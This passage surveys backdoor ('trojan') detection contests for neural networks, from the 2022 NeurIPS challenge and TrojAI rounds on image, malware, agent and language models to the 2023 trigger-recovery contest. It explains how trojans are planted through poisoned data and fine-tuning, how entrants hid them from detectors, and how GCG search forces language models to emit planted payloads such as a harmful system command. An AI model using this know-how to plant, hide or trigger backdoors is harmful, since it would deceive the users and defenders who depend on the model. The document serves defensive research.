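Unlike Neural Cleanse, the winning detectors also learned from hundreds of labelled networks made the same way as the test networks. Labelled networks were not enough on their own, since MNTD learned from them too but used only their outputs and reached an AUROC of only 63.4. The difference between clean and trojaned networks was evidently much clearer in their weights than in their responses to the inputs MNTD used.

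The comparison was a little unfair to the baselines. The organizers had written their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the contest's networks. Co-organizer Mantas Mazeika, posting as mmazeika (2022), told entrants in *Primary Round Concluded* that he had not yet asked the original developers to confirm that these versions were correct.

A good trigger search could still find signs of most of these trojans. HRI and Exness used trigger search as part of their methods for the analysis tracks, and PurdueRutgers combined K-Arm with another search method, PixelBackdoor. PurdueRutgers named the right target label for 96.2% of networks, while random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time, averaged over the four collections. Naming the target is easier in one respect than detecting the trojan, because the entrant knows that every network has a trojan and only has to pick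 the most suspicious class. A detector must also judge whether one network's most suspicious class is more suspicious than another's.

### A mark of trojans or a mark of fine-tuning

Simple statistics of the parameters separated trojaned networks from clean ones almost perfectly. This surprised Mazeika and colleagues, because networks are very large inputs for a classifier and the organizers had deliberately kept the trojaned ones similar to the clean ones. The researchers suggested that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters. That would help defenders, who would not need to guess what the trigger looks like, or even whether it is a patch or a filter.

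If the clean networks had no extra training to match the fine-tuning of the trojaned ones, a detector could also have scored 99.98 without detecting the trojans themselves, by recognizing which networks had been through a second stage of training. The signs of that second stage would be a preparation trace, like the raised norm in the earlier invented example.

The published descriptions do not settle which explanation is right. Mazeika and colleagues describe how the trojaned networks were fine-tuned but do not say whether the clean ones received a matching amount of extra training. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page repeats their description, and neither that page nor the challenge's FAQ supplies the missing detail. Even with equal numbers of training steps, the two groups would not have been fully comparable, because the extra terms that kept trojaned networks close to clean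 ones could also have changed the weights in detectable ways.

Within days of the contest's start, an entrant found a loophole in the detection track's validation set. Mazeika announced a replacement set and a new rule in the forum post *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (mmazeika, 2022). He did not reveal the loophole, but the new rule banned several of the same kind. One involved a counter, stored in some networks, of how many batches of training data they have processed. If only the trojaned networks had extra training, this counter would identify them without any analysis of their weights.

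The same rule allowed entrants to use any feature derived from the trained parameters. They could not read the number of training steps from the counter, but they could use whatever effect those steps had on the weights. The rule therefore did not separate marks of a trojan from marks of the training procedure. It was still sensible for a competition, because the organizers could easily remove a counter and entrants need to know what is allowed.

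MNTD's AUROC was nine points lower on the replacement set. mmazeika attributed this to random variation in the triggers and target labels. But if the same trained detector scored both sets of 1,000 networks, chance would typically account for a difference of only two or three points, so something else may have changed too.

Some later evidence supports the organizers' reading. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small classifiers of clothing images, some clean and some trojaned, all from random weights. With the weights sorted, a linear classifier trained on only 20 of these networks reached an AUROC above 95. Extra fine-tuning cannot explain that result, so a trojan can leave a detectable trace in the weights without it. But the experiment does not show whether the 2022 detectors used traces of the trojans or of the extra fine-tuning, and the 2022 networks may well have had both.

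The contest also gives too little evidence to reassure defenders that attackers can hardly avoid leaving a clear mark in the weights. The detection track showed that one way of inserting trojans left such a mark, but not what would happen if attackers tried to avoid it. The evasion track invited entrants to hide trojans, but none of the three detectors used to score their work examined the weights.

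### No new networks, and a method for each collection

The organizers barred entrants from training their own trojaned networks because that would have given teams with more computing power an unfair advantage. They relied partly on trust and partly on inspecting the winners' code. Entrants could combine networks from different tracks, but the organizers had supplied all of those too.

This rule made the competition fairer, but it also made the detectors narrower. A team could not add trojans made in other ways to its training set, though doing so might have forced its detector to learn features that different kinds of trojans share. Teams also had little opportunity to check for the fine-tuning effect by giving some clean networks harmless extra training. The Trojan Detection Challenge's tracks page banned training additional networks to enlarge the data set, while its general rules banned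 only training from scratch, so it was unclear whether this check was allowed. Teams also had no incentive to run it, because a detector that stopped using a helpful artifact would have scored lower.

Most winning entries used different methods for different image collections and network designs. Mazeika and colleagues report strong results from Exness's layer statistics on the digit networks and the two sets of photograph networks, but mention none for the traffic-sign networks. The 99.98 score may therefore not come from a single detector that works across all four collections.

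This seriously limits anyone checking a downloaded model. A classifier of parameters needs labelled examples that have the same design as the suspect model and were trained on a similar task. The contest supplied 125 clean and 125 trojaned models for each collection, but nobody is likely to have that many copies of a large model that is expensive to train even once. Mazeika and colleagues left open whether a unified method could do as well.

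### Rewarding scores below chance

In the evasion track, each entrant received 200 specifications of a trigger and a target label, and trained a digit classifier to match each one. The trojans had to work on more than 97% of triggered images. The organizers then ran three detectors on these networks and on clean ones. An entrant's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and lower scores were better.

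One of the detectors was MNTD, which the server trained on the submitted networks. The other two used fixed formulas, one based on the network's accuracy and the other on specificity, meaning how selectively the trojan responds to its own trigger. The specificity detector put random triggers on ordinary images and averaged the network's predictions. If many of these triggers set off the trojan, the average would lean heavily towards one class, and the suspicion score would be high.

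The organizers had assumed that 50, the level of chance, was the best an evader could do. But an AUROC of 20 is not evidence of a well-hidden trojan. It means that clean networks get the higher suspicion score in 80% of pairs, so a defender who reverses the ranking has a detector with an AUROC of 80. In general, reversing a detector with an AUROC of a gives 100 − a. Two invented entries illustrate the problem:

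| Entry | MNTD | Accuracy detector | Specificity detector | Contest score | Highest AUROC if reversal is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| B | 52 | 49 | 51 | 52 | 52 |

Entry A wins the contest although its trojans are much easier to detect. On the two fixed tests, its networks look less suspicious than real clean networks, and a detector can use this consistent difference. A better score would replace each AUROC below 50 with 100 minus that AUROC before taking the highest.

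A defender without labelled examples would not know that the trojans overshoot, and so would not know to reverse the detector. They could still measure how far a network is from the typical clean network in either direction.

Di Tang won with 49.3, followed by NJUST with 52.6 and HRI with 54.2. Since the score was the highest of the three AUROCs, all three detectors were below chance on Di Tang's networks. The flaw could have affected the order of the leading entries, but it does not overturn the main result, because Mazeika and colleagues report that all the winning methods still beat the organizers' own hard-to-detect trojans after allowing for reversal. MNTD performed at chance level on the winning entries, even though it had trained on networks from the same submissions.

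### A second insertion method

The final round tested whether detectors from the first track could detect trojans inserted by a new method. The organizers had planned to use the winning method from the evasion track but instead used the method from NJUST, the runner-up. Triggers and target labels came from the same distribution as before. Entrants received no labelled examples of the new trojans and were supposed to use their existing detectors without modification. According to mmazeika (2022), in *Final Round Dataset*, the aim was partly to measure the effect of a shift between the training and test networks.

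The baselines did badly, with AUROCs of 60.3 for Neural Cleanse, 49.8 for MNTD and 49.0 for ABS. Di Tang and IUB reached 100.00, and Exness came third with 99.7. These scores are the contest's best evidence that the detectors had learned more than a quirk of the organizers' own recipe, because detectors that relied only on such a quirk should have scored poorly on models made with a different recipe.

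However, the rules allowed detectors to adapt to the new networks. In August, Pleskov of Exness had asked on the contest forum, in the thread *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?* (pavel.pleskov, 2022), about pseudo-labelling, which means training a detector on its own predicted labels for unlabelled networks. The organizers replied the next day that entrants could use it on the validation and test sets, along with clustering, which groups similar networks.

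The final round had 1,000 networks, half of them trojaned, so a team could look for two groups in the weights without labels. Its earlier detector would then only need to identify the more suspicious group. Mazeika and colleagues do not say whether the final-round winners did this. A user with a single downloaded model could not do it, because finding groups requires many models.

The new trojans may also have resembled the old ones in the weights. The organizers' account does not explain how NJUST inserted its trojans or whether the clean and trojaned networks in the final round had the same amount of training. If NJUST also made its trojaned networks by fine-tuning clean ones, a detector that only recognized fine-tuning would have passed this test too. NJUST built its method to defeat MNTD and the two fixed detectors, so it had no reason to disguise the layer statistics that Exness used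 or the raw parameters that IUB classified.

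## TrojAI's later rounds, 2022 to 2024

In the 2022 NeurIPS challenge, a detector may have scored well just by identifying which networks had been fine-tuned. This shortcut was less useful in TrojAI's later rounds, because the test team usually fine-tuned the clean models as well as the trojaned ones. However, the team often started all the models of one design from the same public model, which helped detectors in another way.

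Between December 2022 and October 2024, TrojAI also added malware detectors, agents that move through simulated worlds, and large language models.

### Malware detectors and simulated agents

The first malware round, in December 2022, used networks of two to seven layers that classified PDF files as malicious or not. Their input was 135 numbers about each file, such as its page count and how many JavaScript objects it contained. According to Reese and colleagues, the test team made each trigger by measuring which of these numbers most influenced a clean model, then setting between 3 and 30 of the most influential to either their most common or their least common values in the data. The team kept only combinations that a valid PDF could have.

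The team planted these trojans by adding the trigger to harmless files and leaving them labelled as harmless, so someone checking the training data would find every label correct. A model trained on these files learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless, so it classifies malicious files that carry the trigger as harmless too.

Later rounds covered Android apps and network traffic. The traffic models read the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28-by-28 greyscale image and predicted whether the traffic came from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The team put the trigger only in the packets' content so that the headers stayed valid.

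Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, needed a different way of planting trojans. In LavaWorld, the round of July 2023, the agent has to cross a grid to a green goal without stepping into lava, and it sees the 7-by-7 block of squares ahead of it. Reaching the goal at step t of at most T gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, which is higher for faster crossings. To insert a trojan, the team sometimes multiplied the numbers the agent saw by one constant and added another. When this trigger was present, the team rewarded the agent for entering lava instead of reaching the goal.

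Few attackers could alter the signal between an agent's sensors and its network. In the next round, the team scattered the lava at random and used a cross of five lava squares, a natural but unlikely arrangement, as the trigger. The triggers in two rounds in autumn 2024 were patterns of coloured wall squares and the movements of bystanders around a simulated vehicle.

A detector from SRI carried over between the two LavaWorld rounds without any tuning. It calculated how a small change in each input of an ordinary grid affects the agent's preference among its moves and its estimate of future reward. Lava in view reduced a clean agent's preference for moving towards it, but did not do so in the trojaned agent that Reese and colleagues show. A classifier that used these sensitivities reached an AUROC of 0.99 in the first round and 0.98 in the second. This looks like a function trace, since both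 trojans make the agent enter lava, so the result gives little reason to expect the detector to work on a trojan that causes different behavior.

### Why a shared starting point helps a detector

Two networks trained from different random starting weights can become equally accurate with very different final weights, so subtracting one from the other leaves mostly noise. Fine-tuning usually changes a network's weights only a little. If the original network is public, a detector can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned ones to isolate the change.

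Suppose that a certain weight in the public model is 0.500, and that fine-tuning moves it to 0.503 in clean copies and 0.509 in trojaned ones. After subtraction, the comparison is between 0.003 and 0.009. Among networks trained from scratch, the same position might hold −0.4 in one and 0.7 in the next, and nobody would notice a shift of 0.006. (The numbers are invented.)

This advantage for detectors was one reason the test team trained models from scratch where it could. According to Reese and colleagues, however, trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch.

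The team had to fine-tune existing large language models, because training even the smaller ones from random weights would have taken too much computing. The largest in the programme had 9 billion parameters. The 24 models of the first language-model round occupy about 12.7 gigabytes each, compared with 0.1 gigabytes for a Round 1 image classifier. Training them from scratch would have meant repeating the most compute-intensive stage 24 times, whereas fine-tuning let the team reuse the result of one such run.

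A shared source is also realistic in some cases. An attacker can download a popular model from a public library such as Hugging Face, fine-tune a trojan into it and upload the result under a similar name. A defender who recognizes the original can subtract its weights from those of the upload. But harmless fine-tuning changes the weights too, and public libraries hold models fine-tuned for many purposes. In a TrojAI round, the detector only had to separate models made with the organizers' clean training procedure from models made with their poisoned one.

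### Weight statistics at ICSI

The team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) extended the approach Exness used in the 2022 challenge. Besides common statistics such as extreme values, averages and norms, the team used singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions, and the skewness of the weights' distribution. It could calculate these statistics for a whole layer or for each of its channels. It then typically classified the networks with a random forest or a gradient boosting machine, both of which combine many decision trees.

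Reese and colleagues report the results below for Rounds 12 to 18. Each average size is the data set's storage divided by its number of models.

| Round | Task | Public training models | Average size (megabytes) | ICSI's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | PDF malware | 120 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 295 | 0.75 |
| 14 | LavaWorld agents | 238 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 572 | 0.95 |
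| 16 | Randomized LavaWorld agents | 222 | 69 | 0.95 |
| 17 | Android malware | 120 | 8 | 0.99 |
| 18 | Network traffic (probably) | 48 in the first version | 61 | 0.72 |

The three scores of 0.99 all came from models smaller than 10 megabytes. Reese and colleagues think that planting a trojan in a small network requires large changes to individual weights, while in a large network it can be spread over many slight changes. In a test that used the same data and type of trigger, ICSI's detector did worse as model size increased. The team warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because larger models also produce more statistics, which require more training examples, and because trojans may be easier to detect in some designs than in others.

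Differences between the training and test models are a more likely cause of Round 13's low score than model size. Huster and colleagues describe the two sets as having different distributions and triggers. The round also mixed several data sets and network designs. Size can't fully explain the low score, because the question-answering models were almost twice as large as Round 13's object detectors, yet the score was 0.95 for question answering and 0.75 for object detection. The two rounds had practically the same number of training models.

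Trigger inversion worked better on that mixture. ODSCAN, from the team of Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, reached 0.93 in Round 13. Searching an object detector is slow because the trigger could affect any pair of classes and any of the model's many candidate boxes. In an earlier object-detection round, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, and the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN runs a few search steps on all the boxes, then continues only with those that the patch is pushing towards the target class. It also restricts the patch to polygons, which helps it find a precise trigger. TrojAI's patches were polygons, so this success also depended partly on how the organizers made their triggers.

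Round 18 is harder to interpret. Reese and colleagues label it only as a third malware round, but judging by the order of dates, it probably used the network-traffic models of February 2024. There were only 48 training models, split between two designs, so a detector would have had few examples of each. The designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, were also large for a task with only 784 bytes of input, and would have had plenty of spare capacity to hide a trojan. SRI's trigger inversion scored just 0.71 on the same data, so weight analysis was not the only method that struggled. In March 2024, the test team issued a new version with 384 training models and randomized the network addresses in the data so that the classifiers would not overfit them. Because the team made both changes at once, a better score on the new version could not have been attributed to either one alone.

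The choice of statistics made a large difference too. On the PDF round, ICSI reached 0.99, while an SRI detector that used histograms of the weights and treated all layers as interchangeable scored 0.67. When SRI trained a network on the raw weights instead, the score rose to 0.80. SRI suspected that ignoring layer order was one cause of its weaker results.

### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues, most of them at the contractor Peraton Labs, tested whether trojans make a network's weights larger, since a trojaned network has to react strongly to a small trigger. In ResNet image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round, the average weight norms of clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that using them to detect trojans was no better than guessing. But a random forest that received the norm of each block of weights separately classified 64% of held-out networks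 correctly. The researchers had no good explanation for why the norms contained this information.

They then tried feeding the weights directly to a linear classifier. This method can compare only networks of the same design, because the weights of differently designed networks don't correspond to one another.

To prepare the weights, the researchers divide each block by its standard deviation. If the networks share a public starting point, the researchers also subtract its weights. If the networks began from random weights, a position within a block has no fixed meaning, so the researchers can also sort each block from smallest to largest, which makes it similar to a very fine set of percentiles.

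Their paper does not fix the order of normalization and subtraction, but the order matters. Subtracting the same numbers from every network at the end merely shifts them all equally, which a linear classifier can absorb. If subtraction comes first, normalization acts on the change itself, as in this invented example with four weights:

| Network | Change from the public model | After division by the standard deviation |
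|---|---|---|
| Clean, short fine-tuning | 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Clean, long fine-tuning | 0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Trojaned, short fine-tuning | 0.01, −0.01, −0.01, 0.01 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Normalization removes the size of the change and keeps its pattern. This gives some protection against a preparation trace, because a detector can no longer identify trojaned models just by the larger change that longer training produced. However, longer training can also alter the pattern.

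Next, the researchers have to reduce tens of millions of weights to a manageable number. They test each block separately and keep the 25 that best classify networks held out from the training set. Otherwise, a table of 20 million word-embedding weights could crowd out a more informative block of 64. Within the chosen blocks, they rank each weight by |AUROC − 0.5|, where the AUROC is calculated with that weight alone as the suspicion score. A weight with an AUROC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because the classifier can give it a negative coefficient.

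The best 1,000 weights go into a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a trojan as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where x contains the 1,000 values, w contains a coefficient for each, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to make the average cross-entropy loss small, with a penalty on large coefficients.

When 1,000 weights are picked out of millions, some may separate the clean training networks from the trojaned ones only by chance. Suppose there are 20 clean and 20 trojaned training networks, and ten million independent weights that have nothing to do with trojans. The AUROC of such a weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best 1,000 would reach about 0.85 or more (or 0.15 or less) by luck. With 200 training networks, the 0.85 would fall to about 0.66. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training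 networks per design, though some designs needed only a few.

### What each step contributed

The researchers ran the same method on every round, while most rival entries had been adapted to particular rounds. Rounds 10 and 11 were the object-detection and image-classification rounds of August and September 2022. The standard version does not sort the weights. The AUROCs on the hidden test sets were:

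| Version | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 13 | Round 14 | Round 15 | Round 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Without subtraction | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Without selecting blocks | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| With sorting | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Best other entry | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

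Subtraction raised the score by 0.06 in Round 10, 0.02 in Round 11 and 0.07 in Round 15. It made no difference in Rounds 14 and 16, where the agents started from random weights and so had no reference model. Normalization mattered about as much. In a version with sorting but no subtraction, leaving out normalization lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.08 in Rounds 11, 15 and 16.

Even without subtraction, the detector scored at least 0.90 on the fine-tuned models of Rounds 10, 11 and 15. A common source model therefore seems to help in another way, by keeping the neurons in the same places. A weight at a given position then plays a similar role in every network, so the classifier can compare the networks directly. Withholding the name of the public model would not remove this advantage.

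The effects of sorting mostly fit this explanation. Sorting discards positions, which hurt the detector on the question-answering models, where positions carried information. On the 2022 challenge's CIFAR-10 networks, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 1.00. The LavaWorld agents fit the explanation less well. Like the CIFAR-10 networks, they began from random weights, but the classifier did at least as well without sorting. This may be because some positions, such as the output weights for each possible move, keep their meaning even after a random start.

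Round 13 was the clear failure, with an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing. The researchers concluded that major changes between the training and test models can defeat their method, though smaller changes may not. Using their own classifiers of clothing images, they trained the detector on networks with one type of trigger, a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested it on networks with the other. The AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 with sorting and from 0.45 to 0.63 without it. The detector had evidently learned more than the mark of a particular trigger, but the researchers inserted both triggers and trained all the networks themselves, so the test is weaker evidence of how the detector would handle a change of insertion method.

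Having too few training examples also hurt detection. Round 9 had 210 training models across nine combinations of language task and network design. That left about 23 for each combination's classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After the organizers released the old test set, Huster and colleagues added those models to the training set and scored the detector on the holdout models. All nine classifiers then scored at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77.

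Question answering was the hardest of the three tasks in that round, and on that task the detector did worse with RoBERTa than with the less complex DistilBERT and Electra models. The researchers took this as evidence that spare capacity hides trojans. They suggested that developers could make trojans easier to find by using models no larger than the task requires, but did not test this defence.

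### "Mercury laboratory thermometer"

The first language-model round, in April 2024, had an artifact visible in the models' output. The test team fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to produce a fixed text whenever the prompt contained a fixed phrase. A trojaned model qualified for the round only if it responded correctly to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time.

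A language model learns to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it, so during trojan insertion the models learned to predict the trigger itself as well as the response that follows it. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". In ordinary text, "laboratory thermometer" rarely follows "mercury", but after training on many examples of the phrase in the poisoned data, the trojaned model always continued "mercury" that way. The responses leaked similarly, because the model often completed one when given its first token.

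Reese and colleagues say that this made the trojans very easy to detect. A program can try openings and look for continuations that are suspiciously certain. If a model gives each of the next five tokens a probability of 0.98, the whole continuation has a probability of about 0.90. At a more ordinary 0.3 per token, it would be about 0.002. (These numbers are invented.)

BAIT, from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of several harmless prompts, as the possible start of the response. It then follows the most likely continuations and checks whether each next token stays highly probable across the prompts. SRI's detector looked for memorized sequences by measuring how much the start of a text raised the probability of the rest. Both detectors reached an AUROC of 1.00.

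The leaked trigger was an artifact of training, since a trojan doesn't need a predictable trigger. An attacker could train the model only on its responses, without rewarding it for predicting the words of the prompt. The leaked response is more closely tied to what the trojan does. To produce a fixed sentence, a model must make each token likely once the previous ones have appeared, and the Purdue team proved, under certain assumptions, that this remains true without the trigger. BAIT should therefore work on some trojans that other people insert, if the response has a fixed wording.

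The organizers changed the trojans to remove this weakness. They took questions from an existing collection and used a Llama model to write altered answers, so each question had an ordinary answer and a poisoned one. The trojaned models learned the difference between the two. The trigger was still an exact word or phrase, but it now changed the meaning of the answer, as it did in the models that composed their own advertisements.

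A search like BAIT's has much less to find when there is no fixed response to complete. The change alone did not prevent the trigger from leaking, because a model still trained to predict the words in its prompts could learn to complete the trigger as before.

### A dozen models to learn from

The September 2022 image round came with 288 public training models, the April 2024 round with 12, and the October 2024 round with 11. For a related October 2024 contest on removing trojans from language models, the organizers released only two models, one clean and one trojaned.

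The organizers continued to shrink the sets of example models, as they had begun to do in Round 6. They wanted to encourage detectors that need few examples, since a real user might have few. The small sets put methods such as linear weight classification at a severe disadvantage, although one trojaned model was enough to reveal a feature as conspicuous as the completed trigger.

The April test set was also small, with 12 models. If half were trojaned, there were 36 clean-trojaned pairs to rank, and getting one pair wrong would lower the AUROC by about 0.03. The chance of ranking all 36 correctly by guessing is 1 in 924, so the perfect scores were probably not luck. But four teams had perfect scores, and the test set was too small to show which of their detectors was best. The October round had 136 test models.

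Some methods needed fewer labelled networks from the start. The detector in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) relies on positive weights accumulating in the target class's row of the last layer. It adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the largest sum and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the sums. For invented sums of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 6.3, the result is 2.0/2.3, or about 0.87, which suggests that the fifth class is the target. Labelled networks help in choosing the threshold, because the normal variation between rows depends on the network's design and data, but the detector doesn't need to be trained on them to recognise a trojan.

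Another approach, which Reese and colleagues count among the most successful with little data, trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model, then compares the sizes of their weights with those of the original. If the original contains a trojan, the comparison shows discrepancies, presumably because the students copy its ordinary behaviour without ever seeing the trigger. This approach requires no trojaned examples, but the user has to train several new networks for every suspect model, which would take the most computation for large language models.

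## Contests to recover triggers from language models, 2023 to 2026

Detectors in TrojAI had to determine whether a model contained a trojan. In the 2023 NeurIPS challenge, entrants knew the model contained one and had to find the triggers. Finding an input that set off a trojan was much easier than finding the trigger the organizers had planted. Two later contests set similar problems, one at a 2024 conference on machine-learning security and one run by the trading firm Jane Street in 2026.

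### A thousand triggers for a hundred payloads

The trojan track used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes of 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe the task. Their team, from the research group Confirm Labs, won the contest on the smaller model and came second on the larger. The organizers had fine-tuned each model to continue 1,000 secret triggers with malicious text. In one example, the trigger is an innocent sentence about investing and the payload is a harmful system command, which would be dangerous if the model were operating someone's computer. Each of 100 payloads had ten triggers. (The organizers' abstract, NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), promised "thousands" of trojans per model, but entrants' accounts give 1,000.)

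Entrants received the full list of payloads, the 200 triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of both the trojaned model and the original. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 payloads and could submit 20 guesses for each payload. Someone checking a downloaded model would usually know neither the payloads nor any of the triggers.

Subtracting the weights of a public original had helped detectors in TrojAI's later rounds, but in this contest having the original was not enough to recover the triggers. The organizers had used a form of adversarial training to stop standard search methods from finding triggers easily. According to Straznickas and colleagues, the training also prevented them from working out what the organizers had done inside the models.

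### Two scores and their average

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives the scoring rules. The elicitation score, officially the "reverse-engineered attack success rate", measures how similar the payload is to the model's continuation of each submitted input, when the model always chooses its most probable next token. The resemblance score, officially "recall", is the average similarity between each planted trigger and the closest of the entrant's 20 guesses.

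Both scores measure similarity with BLEU, which counts the runs of one to four words or tokens that two texts share. Suppose the planted trigger is "Please water the plants on Tuesday morning" and the guess is "Please water the plants before Tuesday lunch". The trigger contains five of the guess's seven words, three of its six pairs of neighbouring words, two of its five runs of three and one of its four runs of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives about 0.43. It also penalizes guesses shorter than the trigger.

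Straznickas and colleagues elicited every payload on their own machines. Small numerical differences on the contest's machines made a few inputs fail, so their official elicitation scores were 97% and 98%. No entrant scored above 17% for resemblance to the planted triggers, and random inputs score about 14% to 16% through accidental overlaps. The scores are therefore no evidence that anyone recovered the triggers.

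Maloyan and colleagues state that the ranking used the plain average of the two scores. Scores reported by Suri, an entrant, in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* are consistent with this. His total was 56 at about the stage when his elicitation score was close to 100 and his resemblance score was about 13, and a plain average would give about 56.5.

The table below shows which entries score well on this average. Only the third row comes from the contest. The second row assumes that an entrant finds one planted trigger for each payload and fills the other 19 places with ordinary sentences.

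| Submission | Resemblance | Elicitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random plausible sentences | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| One planted trigger per payload, 19 random sentences | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 | 0.577 |
| Every planted trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hypothetical entrant in the second row achieves something that no real team did, but scores far below the winner. The winner earned 0.494 of its 0.577 from elicitation, and random guessing would have earned nearly all of the remaining 0.083.

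Once several teams had almost perfect elicitation scores, small differences in how closely their guesses resembled the planted triggers could decide their ranking. Maloyan and colleagues describe discarding guesses that were nearly the same as another guess for that payload. The resemblance score counts only the best match among the 20 guesses, so a more varied set is more likely to overlap with a planted trigger by chance.

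### How entrants forced the payload

The leading teams mostly relied on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It starts with any sequence of tokens and uses gradients to estimate which replacements at each position would make the payload more probable. It then tests a random selection of these replacements by running the model, keeps the best one and repeats. The testing is necessary because the gradients only approximate the effect of swapping one token for another.

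Straznickas and colleagues improved the search by changing what it tried to optimize. The usual objective is to maximize the sum of the log-probabilities of the payload's tokens. But when the model always chooses its most probable token, a single unlikely token is enough to derail the payload. Take two invented inputs and a payload of four tokens:

| Input | Probabilities of the four tokens | Sum of log-probabilities | Loss with more weight on the worst token |
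|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | −1.93 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −2.04 | 0.51 |

The usual objective prefers A, whose last token will probably lose to some other token. B is certain to produce the payload, because a token with a probability above one half is always the most probable. The team's objective was a soft version of looking only at the worst token. If each token has a loss x = −ln p, the combined loss for n tokens is

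(1/ω) · ln[(e^(ωx₁) + … + e^(ωxₙ)) / n]

where a larger ω gives more weight to the worst token. The last column of the table uses ω = 1, and a lower loss is better, so this objective correctly prefers B.

Tuning GCG's settings cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. Maloyan and colleagues give the contest's limit as 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Making 20 guesses for each of 80 payloads would take about 53 hours at 120 seconds per guess, which is over the limit, but less than eight hours at 17 seconds.

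In Maloyan and colleagues' comparison, the standard version of GCG had an elicitation score of 0.068, four other published search methods scored between 0.03 and 0.36, and the winning team's version of GCG scored 0.987. Maloyan and colleagues still call high elicitation relatively easy, and report that even simple evolutionary searches, which don't use gradients, achieved it. High elicitation was evidently easy for entrants who had adapted their search to these models.

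### Why so many unplanned inputs work

Entrants called the triggers that the organizers had used in training "intended", and all other inputs that produced a payload "unintended". Unintended triggers are common because training fixes a model's behaviour on only a tiny share of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. If only one in 10^30 of these produced a given payload, about 10^17 inputs would still work.

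An organizer trains the model to produce a payload after ten particular triggers, and perhaps to behave normally after thousands of other texts. The model's response to any other input depends on how it generalizes from this training. It can process an input it was never trained on similarly enough to a planted trigger that it produces the same output. Training against wrong triggers removes some of these unintended triggers, but it can't remove them all. Some may be natural trojans, but Straznickas and colleagues attribute many of the unintended triggers in the contest to the insertion of the planted ones.

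The trigger an attacker plants may not be the one that works best. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the planted triggers to see whether it could find better ones nearby. In the smaller model from the contest's test phase, it could not improve on about 33% of them, which were therefore local optima. In the corresponding model from the development phase, the share was 5.5%.

Fifty steps of search starting from the planted triggers moved the payload's log-probability 30% closer to zero in the test model and 70% closer in the development model. A payload with an initial probability of 0.5 would rise to about 0.62 in the test model and 0.81 in the development model.

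This is a serious problem for any method that ranks inputs by how strongly they elicit the payload, because the search will usually move away from a planted trigger even if it starts there. Suri tried such a ranking after noticing that the known triggers made their payloads very probable. He kept searching after finding working inputs, then submitted the 20 inputs for each payload that made it most probable. His resemblance score rose from about 13 to 16, which is still what random inputs score.

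The difference between the two models shows that recovery depends partly on how carefully the organizers inserted the trojans. Straznickas and colleagues also found it harder to elicit payloads from random starting points in the test model, probably because it had received extra adversarial training. They suggested that more of this training might remove more of the unplanned triggers.

### A shortcut through other trojans

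Straznickas and colleagues could speed up the search for one payload's trigger by starting from a known trigger for a completely different payload. This often took far fewer steps than starting from random tokens or from passages of the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Sometimes one to three steps were enough.

Maloyan and colleagues describe exploiting this by starting searches from a pool of known triggers and adding each new working input to the pool. They credit the discovery to Straznickas and colleagues, so their account does not independently confirm it. Suri's account is better evidence because he reports seeing something similar in his own runs. While he searched for one payload, the model's intermediate outputs included payloads for other trojans. Starting from known triggers then raised his total score from around 20 to around 30.

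This shortcut probably arose because the organizers trained 1,000 trojans into one model together. The model may have learned a shared internal state for producing planted payloads, with smaller differences determining which payload it produced. If so, an input that already reaches this state would need few changes to produce another payload. Suri considered roughly this explanation, as did Straznickas and colleagues.

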